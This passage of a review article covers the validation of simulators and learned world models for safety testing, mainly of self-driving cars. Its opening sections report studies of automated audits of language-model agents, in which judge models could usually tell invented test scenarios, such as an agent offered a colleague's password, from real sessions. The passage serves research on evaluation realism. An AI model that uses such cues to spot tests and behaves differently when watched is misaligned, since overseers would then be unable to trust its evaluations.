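4. A copy of the tested model compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

In the main experiment, the auditor started with four drafts, revised each one twice, and continued with the winner of a knockout contest between them.

The same researchers built a coding scaffold called DISH, which runs the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The program supplies its usual instructions, tools and reminders, while the auditor still invents the user's messages and the tool results. The table shows each method's realism win rate. The methods have separate baselines because the researchers tested DISH on a smaller set of coding scenarios.

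| Tested model | Standard audits | With critique refinement | Coding audits | With real scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement roughly tripled the win rate for the two Claude models and raised it by an even larger factor for GPT-5.5, which started from a very low rate. The gains from the scaffold were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In coding audits, combining the scaffold with a version of critique refinement gave the best result for every model, but GPT-5.5's win rate was still only 9 percent. All of these rates are well below 50 percent, so the judges could usually pick out the audit.

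Unusual tasks don't fully explain the gap. Ahlqvist and colleagues also took the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, had the auditor recreate the rest, and compared each result with the original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the best single method still had a win rate below 20 percent. The tasks were real and ordinary, so the auditor's imitation of the environment must have made the recreated sessions recognizable.

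Critique refinement also made the auditor follow its instructions less closely. The effect was largest with GPT-5.5, where a score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Only 9 percent of GPT-5.5's critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49 percent of Opus 4.8's. This resembles the trimmed tail in traffic simulation, because in both cases the easiest way to make a dangerous situation look ordinary is to remove the danger.

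### Starting from a real session

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, reduce how much of the test is invented. They cut a real coding session at a natural break and let the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, steering towards a chosen situation. In one such situation, the agent can't upload its work because its password has been rejected, and a colleague's valid password is in a nearby file.

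The continued sessions had a win rate of 42 percent, compared with 43 percent for the real sessions they came from. Audits built from scratch for the same situations had a win rate of 29 percent. The real sessions are a better benchmark than 50 percent, because some genuine sessions look less typical than others. The comparison covers 90 continued audits but only 10 original sessions, and differences between those sessions accounted for 92 percent of the variation in win rate.

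This is the closest match to real use in any of these studies, but part of every continued transcript is real. A judge who reads the whole transcript may take it for genuine because of the recorded part, even if the invented ending would look suspicious on its own. Lim and Neo's three situations are also close to everyday programming: a missing permission, a locked file, and a user who only asks questions. Their results don't show whether an auditor could lead a real session into something as unusual as the shutdown scenario without the judge noticing.

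## The view that the simulator must be validated before its results count

A test can give a false result even when its scenario is common, physically possible, avoidable and indistinguishable from a recording, because the simulator may respond wrongly to what the tested agent does. In cut-in B, the tested car has to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a crash. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s², but the world model used for the test learned from gentle drivers and generates images in which the car slows at only 3 m/s². The images then show it hitting the other car at a relative speed of 6.3 m/s. If the tested car doesn't brake at all, a world model trained on data with hardly any crashes may show the car ahead speeding up and the gap opening again, so the test misses the crash.

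The scenario is sound in both cases, so the evaluator has to check the simulator itself to find the error.

### How engineers accredit a conventional simulator

Engineers who base safety decisions on simulation check the simulator through a procedure called verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the program calculates what its designers intended. For a car that brakes at 7.8 m/s² from 30 m/s, the simulator should give a stopping distance of 58 m. Validation compares the simulator with reality. If a real car takes 62 m to stop on a dry test track, the simulated distance is 4 m too short. Accreditation is the decision that such an error is small enough for a stated purpose. An error of 4 m may be tolerable when comparing two braking systems, but not when testing whether a car stops before a pedestrian crossing.

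Validation can also cover the software that interprets camera images. *C-DFF* (2026) compares how such software responds to real street scenes and to computer-generated copies of them. It checks whether the responses match and whether they depend on the same things in both versions. Software that detected a pedestrian from the body in the real image but from the shadow in the copy would give matching answers for different reasons, so its answers might not match in the next scene.

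Formal standards exist for simulation in general, including one from NASA that *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) cites. Vehicle regulators now have similar requirements. UN News (2026) reports that new global rules for automated driving require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists the amendment among the texts submitted for a vote in June 2026.

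### Why a world model reverses the usual trust

A conventional simulator is built from models of physical components, such as tyres and sensors, and engineers can test each model separately. The equations for tyre grip apply to any manoeuvre, so measurements on a track also support predictions about crashes that nobody has recorded. Conventional simulators still have errors, and sometimes give different results from each other, but engineers can measure the size of these errors. They can then trust the simulator when they use it to test an agent whose behaviour is unknown.

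A world model is a neural network trained on recordings, and the agent being tested often is too. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich call it a trust inversion when an evaluator uses one unverified learned system to judge another. They propose a standard that a world model should meet before its results count.

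Proponents of this view worry mainly about which actions the training data contain. Suppose the recordings include 10,000 occasions on which a driver came within 10 m of a slower car, and the driver braked every time. The world model can only extrapolate to predict what happens if a driver accelerates instead. Careful drivers never do this, but a defective driving program might, so the model is least reliable for the actions that a safety test most needs to catch.

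The problem is smaller for simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene in three dimensions and show it from new positions, because engineers can compare their images with the original recording. A fully generative model generates futures that have no recording. Oefinger and colleagues conclude that its error is unmeasurable. This is true of events that nobody can stage, but too strong in general, because an evaluator can compare the results of the same test in the model and on a road.

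An auditor that makes up tool replies for a language-model agent is also an unverified learned simulator. For coding tasks, evaluators can often avoid made-up replies by running the agent's commands on a real computer, but a computer can't supply the real replies of an invented colleague.

### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues arrange their standard in five levels. A world model has to meet each level before it can claim the next.

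| Level | What the evaluator may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0: picture quality | Nothing about the tested agent | The video resembles real footage and stays stable over time |
| 1: response to actions | Different actions lead to different outcomes | The video changes systematically with the commanded action |
| 2: declared limits | Results are valid under stated conditions and for a stated time | Responses match real behaviour within the limits, and software detects and refuses inputs outside them |
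| 3: attribution of failures | Failures at and beyond the limits are visible and have a known source | Known signs of simulator failure, and a procedure that separates the simulator's errors from the agent's |
| 4: agreement with reality | Within the limits, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

Results become valid at level 2, but count as evidence of safety only at level 4. Oefinger and colleagues derived the levels partly by analogy with conventional simulation, and have not yet shown that the levels are sufficient and in the right order.

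At level 2, they suggest conformal prediction as one way to detect unfamiliar inputs. The evaluator scores every scene in a set of ordinary recordings by how unusual it is, and sets a threshold that only 5 percent of them exceed. The simulator then refuses any new scene that scores above the threshold. As long as new ordinary scenes resemble the recordings, it is guaranteed to refuse only about 5 percent of them. There is no such guarantee that it will refuse unfamiliar scenes, because that depends on how well the score separates them from ordinary ones.

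### Better pictures, worse control

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two openly available driving world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Each model received 400 commands, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, including curves, starts and stops. A separate neural network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

They measured picture quality with the Fréchet Video Distance, which uses a neural network to reduce generated and real videos to lists of features, then compares the statistics of the two sets. A second version is more sensitive to faults in motion.

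| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Same, more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres performed | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of runs ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average path error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

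Vista generated better pictures than Epona but followed commands much less well, so an evaluator who chose between them by picture quality would pick the worse simulator. This one case is enough to show that good pictures don't guarantee good control, though two models are too few to tell how often this happens. The comparison also wasn't quite even, because Vista's videos came from an earlier benchmark while the researchers generated Epona's themselves.

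Both models passed level 1 because they performed the right manoeuvre significantly more often than the 12.5 percent expected by chance. This standard is low, since Vista met it despite performing the wrong manoeuvre two times out of three.

The time limits in the last row are also generous. The researchers chose 1.8 m because it is half the width of a US traffic lane, but they averaged the error over the whole run. The average grew roughly in proportion to the length of the run, so the error at the end was about twice the average, or some 3.4 m. Part of this is measurement error, because the network that estimates the paths is off by 0.77 m on average even for real videos.

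Even with these limits, neither model could be used for all of the cut-ins. A car that brakes just hard enough to avoid a crash needs 2 s to match the other car's speed in cut-in B and 4 s in cut-in A. B is too long for Vista, and A is too long for both models. An error of 1.8 m along the road could also turn a near miss into a crash.

Oefinger and colleagues measured only one part of level 2, the time limit. They didn't compare the generated motion with real physics or test whether either model could detect unfamiliar inputs, so neither model has reached that level.

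### Three kinds of hallucination

Researchers call it a hallucination when a world model generates something that looks plausible but is wrong. In *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) separate cosmetic faults, such as blurred textures, from violations of physical law, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. They use the term "visual conflation" for the mistaken belief that a model understands physics because its videos look realistic.

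Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied where these errors come from. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and arcade games. Each task had an ordinary simulator, so they could compare the model's predictions with the correct outcome.

Their model works in three stages. An encoder compresses the image into a code, a second network predicts the next code from the action, and a decoder turns that code back into an image. In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder get the scene wrong before anything moves. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, the model may show the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. This error changes which routes are open.

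An action-ignoring hallucination is a plausible future that hardly depends on what the agent does. Hansen and Wang expose it by shuffling the actions, so that the model receives an image from one recording and the action from another. They then calculate

action-shuffle ratio = prediction error with shuffled actions / prediction error with the correct actions.

If the model uses the action properly, a wrong action should increase the error. Hansen and Wang count the actions as ignored if the ratio of the error with wrong actions to the error with correct ones is 1.1 or less. For instance, an error that rises from 0.020 to 0.021 gives a ratio of 1.05.

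The test is easy to run on recorded data, but its results can mislead. On a quiet motorway, where nearly all drivers hold their speed, shuffling replaces most actions with almost identical ones, so even a good model would have a ratio near 1. A high ratio shows that the action affects the model's output, but the effect may still be wrong. The world model in the opening example would pass even if it showed the car slowing at half the correct rate.

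In a scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens as the run continues. In the video game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a player has scored.

### Predicting and preventing hallucinations

Hansen and Wang found three warning signs that an evaluator can calculate without knowing the correct outcome:

- The predicted code changes a lot when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again.
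- The prediction is still shifting in the later steps of its calculation.
- Repeated predictions of the same moment, each starting from different random noise, disagree.

Each of the three measures is divided by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise them all. On about 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on, each measure's rank correlation with prediction quality was about 0.80 in magnitude.

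They also tested how well the measures identify particular faults. The chance that a measure was higher for a case with the fault than for one without it was 87 to 89 percent for ignored actions and 92 to 94 percent for diverging scenes. For the amount of motion alone, the chance was 80 and 93 percent respectively. The new measures therefore help detect ignored actions, but are hardly better than the amount of motion at detecting diverging scenes.

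The hallucinations were concentrated in situations scarce in the training data. Hansen and Wang reduced them by training on every task equally often, instead of letting the tasks with the longest recordings dominate. This raised the average action-shuffle ratio by 0.29 and improved longer predictions by the equivalent of an 18 percent reduction in squared pixel error.

New data helped much more. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the original model's predictions were far worse than repeating the last image. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 runs per task, choosing actions for which the first warning sign was strongest, and trained the model further. Its predictions became better than a repeated image, and the action-shuffle ratio rose from 1.12 to 2.00. Data from random actions raised the ratio just as much, and data from human play raised it to 2.42. The targeted data had a clearer advantage over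 random data when a planner used the model to choose actions. The planner scored 0.325 out of 1 with targeted data, 0.228 with random data and 0.362 with human play data.

If a world model hallucinates mostly where data are scarce, its artifacts will be concentrated in the rare events that evaluators want to test, which makes the two harder to separate. The remedy is also harder to apply to driving, because a carmaker would have to stage dangerous situations with real vehicles, whereas Hansen and Wang could collect as many runs as they liked from their simulators. Their model was also fairly small, with 350 million parameters, and they leave open whether the findings hold for larger models or real robots.

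### Borrowing crashes from a conventional simulator

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories*, fill the gap with simulated crashes. Their system, PhyGenesis, generates video from several camera views at once for a given set of vehicle paths. One network corrects any impossible paths, and another then generates the video.

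To train the first network, the researchers recorded crashes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a physics engine. They kept each path up to the impact and then extended it at constant speed, as if the vehicles had passed through each other. From these altered paths, the network had to recover what had happened in CARLA. In one example, a car whose path leads through a guardrail instead hits it and stops. The video network learned from 9.7 hours of simulated clips, including crashes and cars leaving the road, and 4.6 hours of real driving.

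Zhou and colleagues compared PhyGenesis with three other world models on impossible paths in two sets of CARLA scenes. An automatic judge gave PhyGenesis physics scores of 0.71 and 0.87 out of 1, while the best of the others scored 0.60 and 0.70. Two of the score's four components concern picture quality, so part of this lead may have little to do with physics. Human judges preferred PhyGenesis's videos in 71 and 66 percent of cases. The correction reduced the error in the paths from 1.78 to 0.65 in one set of scenes, but only from 1.05 to 0.86 in the other.

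The corrected scenario also differs from the one the evaluator asked for. Its probability and avoidability may both have changed, so the evaluator has to assess it again. The network was trained on vehicles that pass through each other or through obstacles, so it might not detect the fault in cut-in D, where the other car only moves sideways too fast. Its crash examples come from CARLA, so someone still has to validate CARLA.

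### Detecting impossible videos automatically

Another option is to check the finished video. In *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), human annotators rated the physical plausibility of videos from six driving world models on a scale from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 means frequent violations, such as objects that teleport or pass through each other, and 3 means a local but noticeable violation. The models' average ratings were between 2.29 and 2.58.

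Liang and colleagues collected 26,808 ratings of physical plausibility and other qualities, and used them to train a judge called WorldLens-Agent. It takes a video and a description of the criteria, and returns a score with a short explanation. In their examples, it flagged a camera view that lifted off the ground, and buildings and vehicles that passed through each other. They report that its scores agreed strongly with human ratings on videos from a generator not included in its training data.

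The examples show that the judge can detect blatant faults, but not how many it misses. Agreement with human ratings is also easy to achieve when the ratings hardly vary. For five of the six world models, at least three quarters of the plausibility ratings were exactly 2, so a judge that always gave a 2 would usually have been right.

A more basic limit is that the judge doesn't know what the tested agent did. A video of a car slowing gently looks plausible even if the driving software commanded hard braking.

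### Whose failure was it?

Liang and colleagues also tested driving software inside generated worlds. When its decisions had no effect on the simulated car, they earned 71 to 79 percent of the possible points for safety, progress and comfort. When the software controlled the car, the car completed only 7 to 14 percent of its route before it crashed, left the road or ran out of time. Liang and colleagues blame these failures, which would otherwise suggest that the software drives badly, on the worlds' lack of physical and causal realism. They may well be right, but small mistakes by the software also accumulate once it is in control, so the scores alone can't show whether the worlds are to blame.

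*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a more informative comparison. The driving software, traffic, physics and starting positions stay the same, and only the source of the camera images changes, from a world model to a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. Any systematic difference in the results must come from the images. The evaluator still needs to have validated one of the two simulators to decide which result is right. Oefinger and colleagues would also calibrate such comparisons on failures of real cars, but data on those failures are scarce.

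### What agreement with reality can show

Some world models already have the kind of evidence that level 4 requires. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports tests of six versions of its driving software in a world model and in real vehicles. The rankings matched for dangerous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in magnitude. Six versions are very few, so by the usual approximation the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports an even closer match for robots, with a correlation of 0.989 across eight control programs.

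A high correlation makes a simulator useful for choosing the better of two programs, but doesn't mean its failure rates are correct. If a simulator missed half of every program's crashes, the correlation would be perfect, but every simulated crash rate would be half the true one. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found a milder bias of this kind, as robots scored slightly higher in its world model than in reality. Those tests started from situations drawn from the model's training distribution, where Hansen and Wang's results suggest a world model is most reliable.

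### Events that nobody has recorded

Critics can object that this standard rules out using world models to test rare events, which is what evaluators want them for. To check its generated elephant scene against reality, Waymo would need recordings of how its cars behave around elephants, and if it had enough of those, it would have little need to generate the scene. Rejecting every unfamiliar scene would also systematically discard rare events.

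Oefinger and colleagues accept that results outside the declared limits can't count as evidence, but their level 3 requires failures there to remain visible. The evaluator can therefore keep the scenario and label the result as unvalidated. If the car hits the elephant, engineers can try to reproduce the crash in a conventional simulator, or on a test track with an elephant-sized dummy. Until they succeed, the crash is something to investigate and doesn't count towards the crash rate.

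The label matters even more when the car passes the test. Engineers normally investigate a crash and may discover that the simulator caused it, but they have little reason to investigate a pass. If the world model wrongly showed the elephant stepping aside, an unlabelled pass would be false evidence that the car can handle elephants.

Labelling depends on knowing where the limits are, and Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general procedure for finding them exists yet. Every scene is new in some respect, so someone has to decide whether it is inside the limits. For example, a model may have been trained on wet roads, night driving and close cut-ins, but never on all three together.

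## Can a model trained on ordinary data judge how likely a rare event is?

Importance sampling gives the right crash rate only if the natural probabilities in its weights are right. For events too rare to count in the records, these probabilities have to come from a model trained mostly on ordinary traffic. Someone who trusts the model's estimates for such events can accept the probability view almost entirely, but someone who doesn't has a reason to prefer physical limits, or to treat results about rare events as unvalidated until a real test confirms them.

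### What a wrong probability does to a crash rate

The earlier example of 1,000 tests, with 30 crashes and an estimated crash rate of 3 in 100,000, assumed that 1 in 10,000 natural cut-ins is close. Suppose this figure came from a model, and the true frequency is one in a million. The correct weight is then 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001 instead of 0.001, and the correct crash rate is 3 in 10 million, so the reported rate is 100 times too high. If the model instead underestimates the frequency by the same factor, a dangerous car looks 100 times safer than it is.

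Artifacts cause a smaller error in this example. If 10 of the 30 crashes were impossible, their weight should have been zero. The other 20 give a rate of 2 in 100,000, so the reported rate is 1.5 times the correct one. More generally, if a fraction *a* of equally weighted crashes are artifacts, the estimate is 1 / (1 − *a*) times the correct rate. Artifacts would have to make up 99 percent of the crashes to cause a hundredfold error.

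Running a thousand times as many tests would reduce the sampling error from about 18 percent to 0.6 percent, but every crash would still have the wrong weight.

The wrong weight may matter less to an evaluator who only wants to know which of two cars is safer. If both cars crash only in close cut-ins, it affects them equally and the ranking is still right. The ranking can be wrong when the cars have different weaknesses. Suppose a second car copes with close cut-ins but crashes in one ordinary lane change in 100,000, a rate the evaluator knows well. The first car seems three times as dangerous as the second, although its true crash rate is about 33 times lower than the second car's.

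### Why the tail is hard to estimate

The Ann Arbor recordings that Zhao and colleagues used contain 403,581 lane changes. An event that happens in one lane change in 10,000 should appear in them about 40 times, which is enough for a rough estimate. An event that happens once in a million has a two-in-three chance of not appearing at all. If an event doesn't appear, the recordings show only that its frequency is below about 7 in a million, at 95 percent confidence. Most datasets are smaller. Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan had 11,701 recorded examples for the cut-ins in their skill test, so a one-in-10,000 event should appear about once.

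Beyond the recorded cases, the estimate depends on the shape that the modeller assumes for the distribution. Suppose that one recorded cut-in in 10 is at least as close as A, measured by the reciprocal of its time to collision, and one in 100 is at least as close as B. Two standard curves fit both figures exactly:

| Time to collision at most | 2 s (A) | 1 s (B) | 0.5 s (C) | 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
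| Exponential curve | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Power law | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The two curves differ by a factor of 10 at C and by a factor of 10,000 at a quarter of a second. The records for A and B give no reason to prefer either curve. A neural network also extrapolates from its data, but without a formula that an evaluator could inspect.

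### Matching simulated mistakes to crash records

Crashes are rare per mile, but the police record many of them. Liu and colleagues use these records to correct their simulated traffic, which reproduces ordinary driving well but doesn't necessarily produce the right number of crashes. They add human error by giving each background driver a small probability, at every time step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This leads to unscripted dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts.

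The next step is to adjust how often drivers make each mistake. Let A(k, i) be the contribution of error i to crashes of type k, and let I(i) be the factor by which the evaluator multiplies the probability of that error. Then

simulated rate of crash type k = Σ A(k, i) · I(i), summed over all errors i.

A program looks for the factors that bring these rates as close as possible to the recorded ones. Suppose overlooking a car alongside causes 0.4 sideswipes and 0.1 rear-end crashes per million miles in the simulator, and overlooking the car ahead causes 1.0 rear-end crash. If the records show 0.6 sideswipes and 1.4 rear-end crashes, the program has to make the first error 1.5 times as common and the second 1.25 times as common.

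The formula assumes that crashes increase in proportion to errors. Liu and colleagues call this a necessary simplification that holds only for small changes. For example, a crash that requires two drivers to be inattentive at once becomes four times as common if each driver is inattentive twice as often. They therefore keep each factor between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again and repeat the adjustment until the crash rates settle.

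The calibrated simulator had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. Its mix of crash types and locations also resembled Ann Arbor's. Some agreement is built in, because the procedure adjusts the simulator until its crashes match crash records. Liu and colleagues take the agreement as confirmation that the simulator is faithful, but an accurate prediction of something not used in the calibration, such as the number of near misses or the crash rate in another city, would be stronger evidence.

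Matching real crash rates also doesn't show that individual scenarios are as likely in the simulator as in reality. A simulator could have the right number of rear-end crashes but twice as many close cut-ins, if its drivers braked better than real ones. This matters for a self-driving car because crash records contain only the situations that human drivers failed to handle. If humans nearly always cope with a manoeuvre but the software does not, the records are little help in estimating how often that manoeuvre occurs.

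### Using recorded crashes as a guide

Other researchers use crash data to shape the dangerous scenarios themselves. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, describe a generator called CrashSim. They had too few complete crash recordings to train a generator on, so they keep the recordings in a small library and look up a suitable one for each new scenario:

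1. A model that interprets both images and text examines an ordinary traffic scene, along with US statistics on crash types, and picks a conflict that could develop there.
2. The program finds a recorded crash with a similar conflict, context and pattern of movement.
3. It adapts the relative movements and the timing of that crash to the new road.
4. A generator trained on ordinary driving produces the traffic, steered towards the adapted crash.

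The timing matters because drivers usually notice the danger and react before they crash. In the recorded crashes, vehicles slowed more and more sharply as the impact approached, and CrashSim reproduced this. The attacking vehicles generated by two other methods, STRIVE and LD-scene, mostly accelerated into the conflict and hardly reacted. CrashSim also came closest to the real mix of 16 crash types. Peng and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that the recorded crashes mainly improved the vehicles' movements, while the model that interprets the scene mainly improved the mix of crash types.

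The model that chooses the conflicts receives the crash statistics, so the mix is realistic partly because of the instructions. More importantly, the mix shows only each type's share of crashes. An importance weight requires the probability that the scenario occurs at all, including the times when it ends safely. Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a collection of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. An evaluator could use it to compare how cars behave in realistic emergencies, but would need other data to turn the failures into a crash rate.

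In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues describe a generator with a similar gap. They point out that self-driving cars produce less crash data as they become safer, while human drivers keep producing it. Their method, CRAG, uses seven numbers to describe the relative position, direction and speeds of the tested car and a background vehicle. A neural network trained only on human crash data compresses these numbers into a map of risky states. To create a dangerous scenario, CRAG adjusts a model of normal driving until its predictions move into a chosen region of the map. The normal model already captures how vehicles move, so the scarce crash data only have to show which states are risky.

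Lu and colleagues write the resulting traffic as a mixture:

traffic = (1 − γ) · normal driving + γ · risky driving

The program sets γ to 1 when it detects a possible risk and to 0 otherwise, so γ is not a probability. To estimate a crash rate, an evaluator would have to replace γ with how often drivers naturally slip from normal into risky behaviour, which is also rare and has little data.

### Asking for a percentile instead

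The risk percentiles in *How corner is a corner case* avoid the absolute frequency. Liu and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ask how dangerous a future is compared with others that could follow the same moment. They take about one second of recorded motorway traffic as the history, H. A neural network estimates F_H(y), the probability that the smallest post-encroachment time between the tested car and any surrounding vehicle over the next seven seconds will be y or less. A request for risk percentile p then becomes a physical target:

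target post-encroachment time = the smallest y for which F_H(y) is at least 1 − p.

At p = 0.9, for example, the target is the value that only one natural future in ten would reach or fall below. The risk percentile of a given value depends heavily on the amount of traffic. With three to five vehicles in the scene, 31.9 percent of recorded futures had a post-encroachment time of one second or less, which puts one second at about the 68th percentile of risk. With nine or more vehicles, the share was 60.9 percent, which puts one second at about the 39th percentile.

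Each history in the recordings has only one future, so nobody can count how often a particular history leads to danger. The network has to learn that frequency from what happened after similar histories in 9,913 clips.

A second network generates the traffic while a program steers the output towards the target percentile. Liu and colleagues made 1,440 requests, with targets from 0.1 to 0.9, and 1,422 results were within 0.05 of the target. Without the steering, only about a quarter were that close.

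The figure of 1,422 shows how closely the generator follows the first network's estimate, because that estimate is used both to set the target and to score the result. If the estimate were wrong, the generator could meet every target and still produce traffic at the wrong percentile.

Liu and colleagues therefore checked the estimate on 11,649 other clips. In the more dangerous part of the distribution, from the most critical 5 percent of futures to the most critical 30 percent, the predicted and actual shares differed by at most about 0.01. This is accurate enough for a request at 0.9, since an estimated 10 in 100 might really be 9 or 11. But the same error would be far too large for an event estimated at one in 10,000, which could then happen as often as once in 100. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that all the data came from one collection of highway recordings.

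They suggest that percentiles could eventually be used to calculate failure rates too. If a car never fails below the 90th percentile and fails in 5 percent of the scenarios above it, its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. The same calculation for a good car would depend on the top ten-thousandth of the scale, where nobody has checked the estimate.

### The bet on broad video training

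Waymo says most simulation models in the industry are trained only on a company's own driving data, which limits the range of situations they learn from. It expects its World Model, which was trained on a broad range of video, to overcome this limit, even for events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

The announcement supports this with demonstrations, including an encounter with a lion, a drive out of a raging fire, and scenes converted from ordinary dashcam videos. Waymo describes the results as highly realistic, but the announcement contains no measurements of accuracy. It doesn't compare the car's behaviour in a generated scene with its behaviour in a matching real one, or report how often other road users react wrongly.

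Even if the scenes were perfect, they wouldn't show how often such events occur. People film tornadoes and elephants because they are remarkable, so these are far more common in video collections than on the road, and their frequency in the training data is a poor guide to their natural probability. For some hazards, such as floods and tornadoes, an evaluator could use weather service records to roughly estimate how often a car in a given city encounters one. No comparable records exist for a driver who does something strange for a few seconds and causes no crash.

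A world model can also depict several futures for the same moment, most of them harmless. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches these futures for failures. The world models it uses turn random noise into video, so the noise determines which future appears. The noise can consist of around a million numbers, and drawing it at random may take a very long time to produce a rare failure.

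StressDream starts with random noise and adjusts it step by step. A second model classifies whether the resulting video shows a stated event, such as a collision or a spill. StressDream changes the noise to make a "yes" more likely, while keeping it statistically typical of random draws, because unusual noise can produce implausible videos. For example, the square root of the sum of the squares of a million independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is almost always very close to 1,000, so the program penalises noise that departs from this value.

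With this method, the world models revealed 94 percent of possible failures, up from 54 percent. Seo and colleagues also used the results to steer a robot away from risky actions, and its success rate rose from 39 to 71 percent. This is good evidence that ordinary sampling misses failures that a world model can depict.

StressDream is less informative about probability. Seo and colleagues call an outcome plausible if the model's learned distribution supports it. The kind of hallucination that Hansen and Wang studied could meet this definition, since it can also arise from typical noise. The definition also doesn't separate likely outcomes from very unlikely ones. In one experiment, a simulated car's steering command has a 20 percent chance of being reversed at each step, and a sequence of actions counts as dangerous if any pattern of reversals could lead to a failure. A sequence would count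 even if it led to a failure only after ten reversals in a row, which have a probability of about one in 10 million. An evaluator can therefore use StressDream to find failures worth investigating, but not to weight them by probability.

### What went wrong on the road

Waymo's 2026 recalls show which situations caused trouble in practice. These recalls usually mean a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

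Waymo's generated scenes include a flooded cul-de-sac, but the recall concerns faster roads, and neither document shows whether Waymo had simulated a flood on one. The car had also recognised the hazard and then made a poor decision. These facts don't show that the world model failed. A test would have exposed the poor decision only if it had covered the right combination of water, speed and road.

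The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

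The 13 events happened on only three days, and cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. The events are therefore weaker evidence about frequency than 13 events on separate days would be. Treating them as independent would give too narrow a range for the true rate.

Waymo updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways after three of them entered construction zones on separate occasions. Waymo then issued one recall over closed freeway lanes and another over junctions where a person directs traffic. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says Waymo had no final fix by late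 November.

These are all ordinary situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall concerning cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again while its red lights were still flashing. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, argues that familiar elements such as roadworks, speed, traffic and temporary signs combine on the road in ways that training did not cover. Such combinations can be very rare. If five independent features each occur in one scene in 20, all five occur together in one scene in 3.2 million.

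But real features are seldom independent. Suppose one mile in five is driven at night and one in 1,000 passes a closed lane. Multiplying the two rates gives one mile in 5,000 with both, but if road crews close lanes only at night, the true figure is one in 1,000. A model of ordinary traffic can estimate a rare combination well only if it has learned which features tend to occur together.

### How many crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

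The Michigan researchers, Liu and colleagues, also argue that testing shouldn't focus mainly on rare cases. They write that over 90 percent of self-driving car crashes involve no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, citing *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). The figure probably comes from two numbers in that study. About 5 percent of the crashes happened at roadworks or at the scene of an earlier incident, and 1.8 percent resulted from inattention or poor driving. If the two groups don't overlap, about 93 percent of the crashes fall into neither.

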